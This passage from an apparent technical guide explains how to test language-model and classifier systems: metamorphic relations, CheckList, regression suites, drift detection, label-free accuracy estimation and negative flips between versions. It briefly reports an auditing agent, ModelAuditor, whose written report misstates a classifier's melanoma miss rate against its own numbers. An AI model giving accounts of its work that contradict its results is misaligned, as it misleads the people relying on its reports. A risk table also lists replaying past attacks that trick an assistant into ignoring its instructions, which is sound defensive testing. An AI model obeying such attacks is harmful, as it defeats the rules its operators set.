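Cho, Ruberto and Terragni (2025), in *Metamorphic Testing of Large Language Models for Natural Language Processing*, collected 191 metamorphic relations from earlier research and applied 36 of them to GPT-4, Llama 3.1 and Hermes 2 in about 560,000 tests. The models violated the relation in 18% of tests on average, with rates from 0% to 80% for individual relations. The researchers checked 967 violations by hand and found that 62% were genuine faults. Most of the false alarms came from the input transformations. For example, a step meant to introduce a spelling mistake turned "What is the capital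 of Chile?" into a question about its "apitpul".

Repeating a test does not expose false alarms caused by bad transformations. When the researchers ran the failed tests ten times, 46% of these false alarms recurred every time, compared with 21% of the genuine faults. A team therefore has to read a sample of the transformed inputs before it trusts the failures.

A relation also misses errors that the model makes consistently. The researchers had reference answers for the original inputs, so they could compare the two oracles. The model answered the original input wrongly in about 37% of the tests, but the relation failed in only roughly a quarter of those cases (10% of all tests). In another 11% of tests, the relation failed although the original answer was right, usually because the model got the transformed input wrong. A team with a few hundred labelled cases can therefore use relations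 to extend its tests, but not to replace the labels.

A judging model decides whether an output is good enough. It may be a large language model with written instructions, like the GPT-4o judge that Rabanser and colleagues used to look for rule violations in customer service, or a small model that scores how similar two texts are. Cho and colleagues used a small similarity model and counted two answers as equivalent if they scored above 0.8. In question answering, 31% of the false alarms arose because this model failed to match "unknown" with a similar reply that meant the same thing. A stricter threshold for reporting a failure would raise fewer false alarms but miss more genuine failures. The researchers chose thresholds that kept 75% of the genuine failures in a trial set.

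As Terragni points out, the similarity model effectively becomes part of the oracle. A team should therefore keep the judge's version and instructions fixed along with the test suite. Otherwise an update to the judge could look like a change in the assistant. The team also has to measure how well the judge agrees with people. It can avoid much of the problem by using the judge only where simpler checks won't work. For example, the shop can check the database for a refund and use a model only to assess the tone of the apology.

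### CheckList's grid of abilities and test types

By 2020, several language models had matched or exceeded human accuracy on benchmarks while still failing on simple sentences. Ribeiro and colleagues created CheckList to find such failures systematically. The tester draws a grid whose rows are linguistic abilities, such as negation, understanding the order of events and coping with typing errors, and whose columns are three types of test. A minimum functionality test is a set of short, simple examples with known answers. An invariance test makes a change that should not affect the answer, such as replacing one city's name with another's. A directional expectation test makes a change that should push the answer in a known direction. For example, adding "You are lame." to a message should not make its sentiment more positive. The invariance and directional tests are metamorphic relations, so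 they also work on unlabelled text.

The paper's own illustration shows part of the grid for Google's commercial sentiment model in late 2019. The figures are failure rates.

| Ability | Minimum functionality | Invariance | Directional expectation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vocabulary | 15.0% | 16.2% | 34.6% |
| Names of people and places | 0.0% | 20.8% | not applicable |
| Negation | 76.4% | not applicable | not applicable |

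The row for names shows why one type of test is not enough. The model passed every simple example, but its output for a tweet changed in a fifth of cases when the tester swapped one place name for another.

Minimum functionality tests can reveal differences between models that score similarly on a benchmark. BERT and RoBERTa, two research models, correctly classified 91.5% and 93.9% of the benchmark sentences containing a negation. On sentences such as "I thought the plane would be awful, but it wasn't", BERT failed 84.8% of the time and RoBERTa 7.2%. The benchmark sentences evidently contained other clues that let BERT reach the right answer without understanding the negation. Both models are now old, but the reasoning applies to any model that can reach the right answer by a shortcut.

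To see what the grid adds, the researchers asked 18 people with experience in language processing to test a model for two hours. Six worked unaided, six received the list of abilities, and six received the list together with the tools for making templates. Participants in the three groups wrote an average of 5.8, 10.2 and 13.5 tests and found an average of 2.2, 5.5 and 6.2 bugs that they considered worth fixing. Most of the increase in bugs found came with the list of abilities. The template tools raised the number of cases per test from 5 to 198 but added less than one bug per person, a difference that could easily be chance in groups this small.

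### Alteron: the same tests for two versions

CheckList tests one model at a time. *Alteron* (Hossain, Chowdhury and Fuad, 2026) uses similar relations to decide whether a new version of a text classifier is safe to release. The tool first transforms labelled examples by fixed rules and discards any pair of original and transformed text that fails automatic checks. For instance, it rejects a simulated typing error that produces another real word. It stores the remaining pairs with a digital fingerprint, so nobody can alter them unnoticed, and gives the same pairs to every later version of the classifier.

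For each relation, Alteron then selects the original examples that both versions classify correctly, so that differences in ordinary accuracy don't affect the comparison. It measures how often each version satisfies the relation on these examples. If the new version's pass rate falls by more than a set threshold, Alteron flags a regression, and the relation's assigned severity determines whether the release stops. A quick setting tests a small sample after each code change, and a full setting runs every test before a release.

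Hossain and colleagues tried Alteron on four versions of a classifier, the original and three successive updates. They retrained the original model, distilled the result by training a new, usually smaller model to imitate it, and then quantized the distilled model by storing its weights with 8-bit precision. The tests covered nine profiles, each a dataset combined with a family of relations. Two profiles concerned sentiment, two concerned whether one sentence follows from another, and five applied general disturbances such as extra spaces, changed capitals and typing errors. Alteron flagged 16 of the 81 resulting comparisons as regressions and marked 11 of those as serious enough to stop a release. All 16 came from the general disturbances rather than from relations about meaning, such as adding a negation.

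In one case, retraining raised a model's accuracy on MultiNLI, a dataset for judging whether one sentence follows from another, from 46.5% to 72.6%. But on the 7,513 examples that both versions got right, the share of answers that stayed the same after the tool inserted extra spaces fell from 69% to 45%. A benchmark score alone would not have shown this decline. Some of the lost stability may have been worthless, though, because the earlier model was not much better than guessing among three labels, and a model that gives almost every input the same label passes invariance tests easily.

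Distillation produced the most flags. Quantization produced only one, so distillation must account for at least eight of the other 15. Hossain and colleagues suggest that compressing a model can preserve its accuracy while weakening its stability on altered inputs, but they did not test this explanation. It is plausible because a distilled model learns to copy the larger model's answers on ordinary sentences, and that training may not include sentences with stray spaces. Quantization, by contrast, only rounds the existing weights. However, the experiment included one update of each type, and the quantized model only had to match the distilled model, which had already lost some stability.

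### From risks to a frozen regression suite

Software for hospitals, clinical trials or banks needs tests that the owner can justify to an auditor. *Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* derives tests for each of six risks. Its example is an assistant that answers questions about using a clinical research platform.

| Risk | Example of a failure | Main test |
|---|---|---|
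| Factual errors and omissions | The assistant mixes old and current procedures. | Questions with facts that the answer must contain |
| Harmful or out-of-scope advice | It comments on a patient's treatment. | Requests that it must refuse or redirect |
| Privacy and security | It repeats a patient's identifier. | Invented identifiers planted in the documents, which must not appear in replies |
| Bias | It gives large academic centres fuller guidance than small sites. | Pairs of prompts that differ only in one such attribute |
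| Instability under change | It refuses less reliably after a model update. | A frozen suite run on both configurations |
| Misuse | A user tricks it into ignoring its instructions. | Replays of attacks that worked before |

The next step is to decide which layer of the system each test examines. The framework divides the system into the filters that block forbidden inputs and outputs, the code that retrieves documents and assembles the prompt, and the application that the user sees. For a question about a visit window (the range of days in which a trial participant must attend an appointment), an expert writes down the correct range and its conditions, and the test checks that the reply contains them. Wrong answers often come from retrieving the wrong document, so a separate test checks which documents the assistant used and whether they support the reply.

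The team then picks the most valuable cases from all the risk categories, adds failures it has seen before, and freezes the set as a regression suite. After a change, it applies the same oracles to the old and new outputs. The wording of the answer about the visit window may differ, but a missing condition counts as a regression. The team also needs to decide in advance which results block a release. Under the framework, each organisation sets its own thresholds.

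The framework suggests matching the amount of testing to the size of the change. A new model supplier might trigger the full suite, while a minor edit to the prompt would trigger only part of it. This saves money, but it assumes a team can tell which edits are minor. In one experiment by Muse and colleagues, the developers of a coding agent had mainly reworded the instructions for submitting finished work. The share of software issues the agent resolved fell from 56.4% to 50.6%.

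No one has yet evaluated the framework across organisations, so it is unclear how many faults it would catch. It also relies heavily on experts to write the reference answers and settle borderline cases. One way to reduce this work is to turn each expert review into several permanent test cases.

### Choosing which slices to run again

If one of the shop's gift-card refund cases fails after an update, the cause may be chance, but if eight out of ten fail after all passing last week, something has probably broken and the engineers know where to look. In a suite of 300 cases, the same eight failures lower the overall score by less than three percentage points. Slices make such losses visible. They can also save money, because if the cases in a slice behave alike, a few of them can stand in for the rest.

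CASPER, a method by Muse and colleagues, forms such slices automatically and ranks them after each change by how likely performance on them is to have dropped. They tested it on a coding agent and 500 issues from open-source Python projects. They first ran the old version of the agent on every issue and calculated ten measures from its logs, including the share of steps spent on testing and how often the agent returned to the same file. A search algorithm then divided the issues into slices of 5 to 19 issues. Over thousands of rounds, it recombined and altered candidate divisions, favouring those in which issues in the same slice had the same outcome and similar logs, and different slices were far apart.

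The search produced 52 to 60 slices, depending on the agent. On average, more than 97% of the issues in a slice shared the same outcome, compared with 74% to 84% for two standard clustering methods. The slices group issues by how the agent behaved rather than by topic, so a developer may have to read several issues in a slice to see what they have in common.

After a change, CASPER runs one to four issues from each slice on the new version. A classifier trained on earlier changes then labels each slice as worse, better or unchanged, based on how the failure rate changed in this sample and how much of the slice the sample covers. CASPER lists the slices labelled worse first, and sorts each group by the change in the agent's chance of success estimated from the new logs, largest first. The team can then work down the list until its budget runs out.

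The sampling takes 52 to 240 runs, or 10% to 48% of the full 500. Any slices the team then runs in full add to that number, and the researchers don't report the total saving. They measured how quickly a developer working down the list would find the slices that had got worse. Averaged over all budgets, CASPER did 8% to 49% better than a random order, and four issues per slice usually gave better results than one.

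The method's classifier also missed between 12% and 34% of the slices that had got worse when it was tested on changes it had not seen in training. The worst result was for a switch from Claude Sonnet 4.5 to Claude Opus 4.5, which raised the agent's overall success rate from 71.4% to 76.8% but increased the failure rate in 7 of the 52 slices. A missed slice stays on the list but ranks lower, so a team with a small budget may never reach it.

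The comparison with a random order probably overstates CASPER's benefit. Because the slices are so uniform, many contain only issues that the old version failed to resolve, and those slices cannot get worse. A team could put them at the bottom of the list without running anything, and this rule would also beat a random order. The researchers also counted a slice as worse if its failure rate rose at all between the runs, so one unlucky result was enough in a slice of five. The evidence comes only from software repair. To use the method, the shop would need new measures suited to its own logs, such as how many times the assistant looked up an order.

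### Keeping a suite useful

A test suite can become too easy as models improve. A near-perfect score is normal for a regression suite, but it means little if a much weaker version would pass the same cases. If the shop's assistant always handles refunds correctly for one-item orders but only 80% of the time for five-item orders, a slight decline will probably appear first in the five-item cases. The shop should therefore keep some of these, even though they lower its overall score.

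Test cases can also leak into training data. Cho and colleagues used public datasets and noticed that the models sometimes answered heavily garbled questions suspiciously well, probably because the original questions were in the training data. The researchers do not consider this a serious flaw, since their tests still found faults. That is reasonable if the aim is to find faults, but the models may fail more often than the measured 18% on text that was not in their training data.

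A team can cause the same problem itself. After AITEST found faults in its clients' text models, developers retrained the models on the failed cases, which made them more accurate and robust. But once a model has trained on a case, passing it no longer shows that the model has learned the general lesson. The team then needs new cases of the same kind, which a program can easily generate by filling the gaps in a template with different names and products. The template's wording stays the same, so someone should rewrite it from time to time.

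Even a well-protected suite matches real use less closely over time. *Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* warns that fixed sets of forbidden requests become stale as models and usage change. Reference answers also become outdated. If the shop extends its returns period from 14 to 30 days, an old test will fail an assistant that gives the correct period. Ideally, whoever changes the policy also updates the tests that depend on it.

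A team can keep scores comparable and the suite representative of current use by freezing a core of the test cases and regularly replacing the rest with recent ones. It then has to run the old version of the assistant on the new cases too. Suppose the shop's assistant scored 94% on last year's suite and its successor scores 91% on this year's. If the old assistant scores 88% on this year's suite, the new cases are harder and the successor is three percentage points better.

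## Testing under data shift

The shop can keep its test suite up to date by adding recent cases, but customers may change faster than staff can label their messages. A team can prepare for data shift by testing the model on data that differ from current data in ways that are likely to occur. It can also look for shift in live data and estimate the model's accuracy on new cases before anyone has labelled them.

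### Three kinds of shift

Suppose the shop also uses a classifier that sorts incoming messages by topic. Let x be a message and y its correct topic. Then p(x) describes how often each kind of message occurs, p(y) how common each topic is, and p(y given x) which topic is correct for a given message.

| Kind of shift | What changes | What stays the same | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covariate shift | p(x) | p(y given x) | More customers write short messages on their phones, but each message still belongs to the same topic as before. |
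| Label shift | p(y) | p(x given y) | After Christmas, refund requests rise from 20% to 50% of messages, but they read as they did in summer. |
| Concept shift | p(y given x) | Possibly p(x) | The shop decides that complaints about very late parcels now belong to the refunds team. |

The shop can detect a change in p(x) directly from unlabelled messages. It can usually detect a change in p(y) too, because, as *Label Shift Estimation With Incremental Prior Update* (2026) explains, such a change usually alters p(x). If the shop can assume label shift, it can also calculate the new mix of topics. Say the classifier flags 90% of refund requests as refunds, and wrongly flags 10% of other messages. If it flags half of this week's messages, the share r of refund requests satisfies 0.9r + 0.1(1 − r) = 0.5, so r is 50%. The shop can't detect a change in p(y given x) alone from unlabelled messages,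 because p(x) stays the same. *Importance Weighting for Unlabeled-unlabeled Learning under Distribution Shift* (2026) describes the kind of shift as generally difficult or impossible to identify from unlabelled data.

Detecting a shift is therefore different from detecting harm. Suppose the classifier is right on 95% of short messages and 95% of long ones. If short messages rise from 20% to 60% of the total, a drift detector should raise an alarm, yet accuracy stays at 95%. Now suppose that 100 of every 1,000 messages concern very late parcels, and the classifier gets 95 of these and 855 of the other 900 right. When the shop changes its rule, those 95 become errors. Accuracy falls from 95% to about 86%, although customers write as before.

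### Building shifted test sets

The most realistic shifted test set comes from a place or period absent from the training data. The team records the source of every labelled example, excludes all examples from one hospital, region or year from training, and compares the model's accuracy on those examples with its accuracy on new examples from the sources used in training.

Koh, Sagawa and colleagues (2020) assembled ten datasets for testing models under data shift in *WILDS*. In one, researchers train a tumour detector on tissue slides from some hospitals and test it on slides from another. In another dataset, a model classified land use in satellite images with 55.3% accuracy for the Americas and 32.8% for Africa. The training data included images from Africa, so the shift was in the proportion of images from each region. A model can do well on the average training image but badly on a region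 that supplied few of the images. For shifts like this, Koh and colleagues judge a model by its performance on the group where it does worst.

WILDS includes only datasets in which the shift caused a large drop in performance. The paper also lists several candidates rejected because accuracy barely changed, among them object recognition for self-driving cars in different locations and the sentiment of Yelp reviews over time. WILDS is therefore a good source of hard tests, but it can't show how often a shift reduces performance. A drop at a new hospital may also occur because its cases are harder for any model. To find out, a team can train a second model on data that includes cases from that hospital and see whether it scores much better there.

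A cheaper option is a synthetic test set, which the team builds by altering labelled inputs in ways that should preserve the label, such as blurring an image or paraphrasing a message. The prompt robustness scores use the same method. The widely used ImageNet-C applies 19 kinds of corruption to photographs at five strengths. Because only one thing changes at a time, the team knows what caused a drop in performance. However, robustness to synthetic changes may not carry over to natural ones. Koh and colleagues cite models that withstand corrupted images but not a change of dataset, and a training method that made models more robust on a standard image dataset but consistently less robust on satellite images.

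*An autonomous agent for auditing and improving the reliability of clinical AI* (Kuhn and Buettner, 2025) describes ModelAuditor, an agent built on Claude 3.7 Sonnet that chooses which distortions to test on medical image classifiers. The agent asks a practitioner what the classifier does and where it will run. Two sub-agents then debate which measures matter and which of 22 distortions, such as altered tissue stains or image compression, are likely in that setting. The agent applies the chosen distortions to a sample of labelled images and writes a report. An audit takes five to ten minutes on a laptop and costs about 50 US cents.

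Kuhn and Buettner used an agent to test an established melanoma classifier, telling the agent that rural clinics would use smartphone cameras. Modest changes in brightness lowered the classifier's sensitivity, the share of melanomas it detects, from 0.59 to 0.47. According to the agent's report, the classifier would miss one in three melanomas. But a sensitivity of 0.47 means that it misses more than half, and it missed 41% before the change, so a team should check the agent's prose against its numbers. On photographs from other hospitals, the classifier's ability to rank malignant lesions above benign ones fell by over 15%. Many of these photographs had the uneven lighting and off-centre lesions that the agent had warned about. This supports the warning, but the test does not isolate the cause because the photographs also differed from the training images in other ways.

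The agent also recommends distortions to add to the training images. Kuhn and Buettner tested this advice on tissue slides from an unseen hospital, on chest X-rays from a different collection, and on skin images from an Australian clinic after training on images from Vienna. Retraining with these distortions recovered 15% to 25% of the lost performance. It worked better than retraining with a generic set, which made the skin classifier worse than using no distortions. Kuhn and Buettner acknowledge that no catalogue of simulated shifts can be exhaustive. The audit also relies on the practitioner to describe the clinic correctly.

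### Detecting shift in live data

A drift detector compares recent inputs with a reference sample and measures how surprising the difference would be if nothing had changed. Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton (2018), in *Failing Loudly*, compared several designs on images. An image has too many values for a simple comparison, so most of the designs first condense it. The best one overall uses the classifier that is already in service:

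1. The team runs the classifier on both samples and records the probability it assigns to each class.
2. For each class, a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test compares the two sets of probabilities. It finds the largest gap between their cumulative curves and converts it into a p-value, the probability of a gap at least that large if nothing had changed.
3. With K classes, the detector reports a shift if the smallest p-value is below 0.05/K. Dividing by K keeps the overall rate of false alarms at or below about 5%.

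This design detected 19% of the simulated shifts with 10 new images, 47% with 100, and 79% with 10,000. It detected large shifts more than half the time with 20 images, but needed 10,000 to do the same for small shifts.

Some of the shifts the detector found were harmless. When the reference photographs showed objects from one side and the new ones showed them from the other, the detector correctly reported a difference, but the classifier's accuracy did not fall. The detector even found a shift between the official training and test sets of MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, because the sixes in the training set lean slightly to the right. The p-value for the sixes was 2.7 × 10⁻¹⁰, but the difference had no worrying effect on accuracy.

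A tiny p-value can result from a large sample even when the shift is small. Suppose the share of Spanish messages rises from 10% to 11%. With 200 messages in each sample, the shop would almost certainly miss the change, while with 100,000 it would be highly significant. If the classifier is right on 85% of Spanish messages and 95% of the rest, accuracy falls by 0.1 percentage points in either case.

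Testers can look for harm by labeling the most unusual new inputs. Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton trained a second classifier to tell new images from old, then checked the original model on the images that the second classifier most confidently classified as new. This distinguished harmful from harmless shifts with far fewer labels than a full test would need. But these images are chosen because they are the least typical, so a low score on them may overstate the overall drop in accuracy.

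*Reliably detecting model failures in deployment without labels* (Nguyen, Shui and colleagues, 2025) presents D3M, which is meant to detect failures without labelled deployment data. The method trains a model whose last layer represents many slightly different classifiers that all fit the training data. These variants are expected to agree where the training data determine the answer and to disagree elsewhere. D3M repeatedly draws a batch of data similar to the training data, samples predictions from the variants and records their largest disagreement with the main model. After deployment, it raises an alarm if the disagreement on a new batch exceeds, say, 95% of the recorded values.

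The researchers tested D3M on hospital records, with a model that predicts whether a patient will die within 14 days. They trained the model on data from before 2018 and ran it on data from each half-year afterwards. The model's performance hardly changed, and D3M raised few alarms compared with the other detectors. When they trained a model on patients aged 18 to 52 and tested it on other age groups, performance clearly fell and all the methods detected the change.

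D3M was less consistent on small samples. With 50 new cases, it detected a harmful shift between hospitals in heart disease data 69% of the time on average, with a standard deviation of 33 percentage points between repetitions. An earlier method, Detectron, detected it 82% of the time, but it needs the original training data and further training during monitoring. Nguyen and colleagues prove that D3M works under certain assumptions about the shift. It can't work without such assumptions, because the variants disagree exactly as much as before if only the correct labels change.

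Work in 2026 has continued to move from detecting any shift to detecting harmful ones. *DriftGuard* (2026), which covers toxic comment moderation, combines general drift signals with signals from harmful content and from the model's own risk of error. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (2026) defines an alarm by performance, so the monitor should react only when the error exceeds its normal level by more than a set tolerance. This is a better target for production monitoring, but it requires a way to estimate the error.

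### Estimating accuracy without labels

*Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* (Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues, 2022) introduced average thresholded confidence, one of the simplest estimators of accuracy on unlabelled data. Suppose the shop's classifier is right on 900 of 1,000 labelled messages. The shop sets a confidence threshold of 0.62 because exactly 100 of the messages fall below it, matching the number of errors. Those 100 messages need not be the ones the classifier got wrong. The following week, 180 of 1,000 new messages fall below 0.62, so the estimated accuracy is 82%. In tests on image and text datasets, the method's estimates were two to four times as accurate as those of earlier methods.

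Another approach predicts a model's accuracy on shifted data from its accuracy on the original data. It relies on a pattern that Miller and colleagues named "accuracy on the line" in 2021. When the two accuracies are plotted against each other for many models, the points often lie close to a straight line. For example, if a model with 80% accuracy on the original data scores 60% on the shifted data, and one with 90% scores 75%, the line predicts 69% for a model with 86%. In *CNS-Bench* (2025), which tests image classifiers on gradually stronger changes, larger models lost less accuracy, but their higher accuracy on ordinary images explained the advantage. *Data Curation Matters* (2025) warns that such predictions can be spurious for models trained on uncurated text embeddings (numerical representations of text).

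Fitting the line requires labels for the new data. A variant avoids this by measuring how often pairs of models agree, because agreement often follows a similar line.

In *ODP-Bench*, Yu, Li and colleagues (2025) compared ten estimators on 29 shifted datasets, using 1,444 trained models. For each dataset, they calculated the rank correlation between the estimates and the models' true accuracy. A correlation of 1 means the estimator put the models in exactly the right order, and a negative value means it tended to rank better models lower. They counted an estimator as effective if its correlation was above 0.7.

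| Dataset | What differs in the new data | Thresholded confidence | Agreement | Effective estimators, out of ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10-C | Artificial corruption of images | 0.95 | 0.99 | 9 |
| NICO++ | Background of photographs | 0.97 | 0.93 | 9 |
| FMoW | Year and region of satellite images | 0.96 | 0.86 | 4 |
| iWildCam | Location of wildlife cameras | 0.67 | 0.51 | 0 |
| Camelyon17 | Hospital that supplied tissue slides | 0.30 | −0.64 | 2 |
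| CheXpert | Patient group in chest X-rays | 0.05 | −0.53 | 1 |

Most estimators did well on artificial corruptions, which earlier studies had used most often, and poorly on many natural shifts. Shortcuts in the training data may explain the worst failures. In one set of portraits, most blond people are women, so models learn to confidently classify blond men as not blond. An estimator that relies on confidence counts these errors as successes.

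Even a high rank correlation may not help the shop. An estimator that overestimated every model's accuracy by 20 points would still have a perfect rank correlation. Such an estimator is good enough for choosing among models, but the shop has one classifier and needs to know whether its accuracy is 90% or 70%.

Researchers can do better in a narrow field where they know what tends to change. *Label-Free Performance Estimation of Deep Learning Based Radar Detectors in Time-Varying Environments* (2026) estimates a radar detector's error rate by comparing its outputs with the mix of classes in the training data. Most estimates were within 10 percentage points of the true rate. The method presumably works less well if the real mix of classes changes.

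### Why every estimate needs an assumption

Garg and colleagues proved that, without labels for the new data, no method can estimate a model's accuracy under every kind of shift. Even if a team knows everything about the old labelled data and the new inputs, it can determine an arbitrary classifier's accuracy on the new data only if its assumptions about the shift leave one possible p(y given x), the probability of each label given the input.

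Suppose, for example, that the shop's refund classifier was tested on 1,000 reference messages, of which 200 were refund requests. It flagged 180 of those 200 and wrongly flagged 80 of the other 800, so it flagged 26% of all messages and classified 90% correctly. It now flags 50% of messages. To keep the arithmetic simple, suppose also that messages differ only in whether the classifier flags them.

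Under label shift, half of the messages are now refund requests. The classifier is still right on 90% of these and 90% of the rest, so its accuracy remains 90%. Under covariate shift, a flagged message still has a 69% chance (180 in 260) of being a refund request, and an unflagged message still has a 97% chance (720 in 740) of being something else. Half of the messages are now flagged, so accuracy falls to 83%. The unlabelled messages are identical in both cases. If p(y given x) can change freely, any accuracy from 0% to 100% is possible.

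*The Label Complexity of Useful Class-Conditional Prediction Sets under Distribution Shift* (2026) explains that more unlabelled data give a more precise picture of the inputs but cannot reveal their labels unless some assumption links the old data to the new. Under pure covariate shift, for example, the shop can use importance weighting. It gives more weight to labelled old messages of the kinds that have become more common, then calculates the weighted accuracy. This also requires the old data to include every kind of message that now arrives.

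### Reproducing the shift on labelled data

A company's own records can sometimes show which assumption is reasonable. *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes a change in the population from a fault in the software that prepares a model's inputs. Its main example is a music streaming service with a model that predicts which subscribers will leave. If recorded listening falls, subscribers may be listening less, which makes them more likely to leave. Or the software may have failed to match some users to their listening history and recorded zeros, even though their behaviour has not changed.

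Each existing estimator handles only one of these causes. Importance weighting treats the shift as a change in the population. Optimal transport, as used here, pairs new records with similar old ones and keeps the old labels, which is suitable when the shift comes from a fault in the data. Leest and colleagues measured how far each estimate was from the model's true F1 score. This score ranges from 0 to 1 and combines the share of leavers the model finds with the share of its warnings that are correct.

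| What changed | Error if the team assumes no change | Importance weighting | Optimal transport |
|---|---|---|---|
| Listening behaviour | 0.12 | 0.01 | 0.41 |
| Matching of users to their history | 0.09 | 0.16 | 0.05 |
| Both | 0.06 | 0.11 | 0.36 |

With the wrong assumption, or when both things changed, an estimator did worse than simply assuming that the score had stayed the same.

Counterfactual testing instead recreates both changes on older data whose labels are known. If the age field is now missing for 60% of users, the team deletes the age from old records at random until the same share is missing, then fills the gaps exactly as the live software does. It weights the old records to match the current population on features the fault did not affect, such as country. It then runs the model on the altered records and compares the predictions with the known labels. The team estimates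 the gain from a repair by repeating the test without that fault and taking the difference between the two results.

The researchers tried this on 12 public datasets with known differences in population and on three sets of records over time, covering subscribers, trip durations and loans. The population differences were real, but the researchers added the missing values, outdated data and changed calculations themselves. With missing values, the method's F1 estimates on the 12 datasets had an average error of 2.6 points on a scale of 100, compared with 4.0 for importance weighting and 4.8 for assuming no change. For the subscribers, the errors were 6.8, 9.9 and 11.2, respectively. For the loans, assuming no change was more accurate than the full method, with an error of 2.9 compared with 3.4.

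A simulated 12-week run on the subscriber data shows how a team might use the results. The labels arrived 37 days late, and the researchers introduced five faults. In week 6, a failed match with user profiles affected many records, but repairing it would have helped little. Incorrectly translated payment codes mattered more. By week 12, restoring up-to-date listening data would have lowered the F1 score. A large fault in the data is therefore not necessarily the one to repair first.

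The method also missed a sharp fall in performance in week 8. The share of subscribers who left had nearly doubled since the week before, and the reconstruction did not capture the cause. Weighting the old records assumes that people with the same unaffected features still behave as they did. When that assumption fails, estimates based on the old labels are unreliable. The main tests also assumed that the team had correctly identified every fault, and the estimates became less accurate when some faults went unrecognized. The researchers have not yet tried the method on real incidents.

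### Labelling a small sample

If the shop can label even 100 recent messages, it no longer has to guess what kind of shift has occurred, but it does have to choose the messages carefully. *Empirical Insights of Test Selection Metrics under Multiple Testing Objectives* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared 15 selection methods, including random choice, on images, text and Android apps. The new data contained corrupted inputs, deliberate attacks, natural changes of source, changes over time or a different mix of labels. The comparison covered 1,640 scenarios, with 13 models and budgets of 50 to 200 labels.

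The best method depended on what the team wanted to do with the labels. Distance-based surprise adequacy (DSA), which picks the inputs that look least like the training data, was clearly the best at finding errors in classifiers. On a mixture of normal and corrupted digits, where the model's accuracy was 92%, DSA picked an average of 125 images per test, of which the model misclassified 115. Treating those images as a fair sample would therefore put the model's accuracy below 10%.

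Selecting inputs at random gave the best estimates of a classifier's accuracy, with an average error of 1.97 percentage points. It beat four methods designed for this purpose, one of which was off by 22.7 points. However, the comparison used unweighted accuracy on the selected inputs. This puts methods that deliberately pick likely errors at a disadvantage, because they need weights to correct for the selection. Other methods were best for choosing retraining data, but the gains were small except after deliberate attacks.

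The ranking of methods changed little from one kind of shift to another, which helps a team that doesn't know which kind it faces. One exception was label shift, where a method that matches the selected sample to the full dataset had an average error of 1.06 points on classifiers, compared with 1.59 for random choice. That result comes from three test settings.

Zhang and colleagues' figure for random choice is close to what theory predicts. If the true accuracy is 85%, an estimate from 100 randomly chosen, labeled examples has a standard error of √(0.85 × 0.15 / 100), or about 3.6 percentage points. The shop would need 400 labels to halve that error.

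Prediction-powered inference can reduce the number of labels needed by combining them with an estimate that needs no new labels. Suppose thresholded confidence puts the accuracy on 10,000 new messages at 88%. The shop labels 100 of them, chosen at random. On these, the same method predicts 90% accuracy, but the classifier gets only 84 right. The prediction is 6 points too high on the labeled messages, so the shop subtracts 6 points from 88% to get a corrected estimate of 82% for all the messages. *Generalized Prediction-Powered Inference, with Application to Binary Classifier Evaluation* (2026) extends the approach to covariate shift and to other measures, such as the rate of false alarms. The approach saves the most labels when the classifier's confidence reliably indicates which messages it gets right. If confidence is a poor indicator, the accuracy on the 100 labeled messages alone can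 be a more precise estimate.

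## Comparing an old version with a new one

Once a team has labelled cases that match current use, it can run the old and new versions on them and compare the results. Comparing only the averages can miss cases that the update broke. Suppose the shop's current assistant gets 800 of 1,000 test cases right and a new version gets 820 right. The update may have fixed 80 cases and broken 60, but the averages would show only the net gain of 20.

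| | New version right | New version wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old version right | 740 | 60 | 800 |
| Old version wrong | 80 | 120 | 200 |
| Total | 820 | 180 | 1,000 |

The 80 cases that went from wrong to right are positive flips, and the 60 that went from right to wrong are negative flips. The change in accuracy always equals positive flips minus negative flips, divided by the number of cases. If both versions get B of T cases right, with P positive and N negative flips, then:

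(B + P)/T − (B + N)/T = (P − N)/T

In the example, that is (80 − 60)/1,000, or two percentage points. The same two averages could also come from 20 positive flips and no negative ones, or from 200 positive and 180 negative. The shop therefore has to check the 60 broken cases slice by slice, since half of them might involve gift-card refunds.

### Two negative flip rates

Researchers use the term "negative flip rate" for two different numbers. *Positive-Congruent Training* (Yan, Xiong and colleagues, 2020) divides the negative flips by all test cases, which gives 6% in the example. *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (Sheng and Lu, 2026) divides them by the cases the old version got right, which gives 60/800, or 7.5%. Multiplying the second rate by the old version's accuracy, 80% here, gives the first.

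An update to conventional software is backward compatible if it still works with everything that relied on the old version. *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams* (Bansal, Nushi and colleagues, 2019) applies this idea to models. Its compatibility score is the share of the old version's successes that the new version keeps. In the example, the score is 740/800, or 92.5%.

Confusing the flip rate over all cases with the flip rate over cases the old model had right can reverse a comparison. In *MUSCLE*, Echterhoff, Faghri and colleagues (2024) tested updates to Microsoft's Phi models on HellaSwag, a multiple-choice test of language understanding. Moving from Phi 1 to Phi 1.5 turned 2.5% of all cases from right to wrong, and moving from Phi 1.5 to Phi 2 did so for 3.1%. But Phi 1 had only 32% of the cases right, so the first update broke 7.6% of the cases the old model had right,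 compared with 4.4% for the second.

The shop can use the rate over all cases to work out how many of its requests will get worse. The rate over old successes is more useful to a customer who wants to know whether something that worked last week will still work.

Both rates also tend to fall as the new version becomes more accurate, because it makes fewer errors overall. Yan and colleagues therefore calculate a relative rate, which divides the number of negative flips by the number expected if the two versions made their errors independently. In the example, the new version is wrong 18% of the time, so if errors were independent it would fail on 18% of the 800 cases the old version got right, or 144. It failed on 60 of them, so the relative rate is 42%.

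### How often updates break working cases

Even training the same model twice produces flips. Yan and colleagues compared two image classifiers that had the same design and training data but started from different random weights. Both were 78.3% accurate, yet they differed on 10.4% of the test images. Equal accuracy means equal numbers of positive and negative flips, so replacing one model with the other would cause new errors on about 5.2% of the images. This happens because many different sets of weights reach the same average error while making mistakes on different images. A large improvement in accuracy doesn't prevent negative flips either. Replacing AlexNet, a much weaker model from 2012, with one of these classifiers still caused new errors on about 3% of the images.

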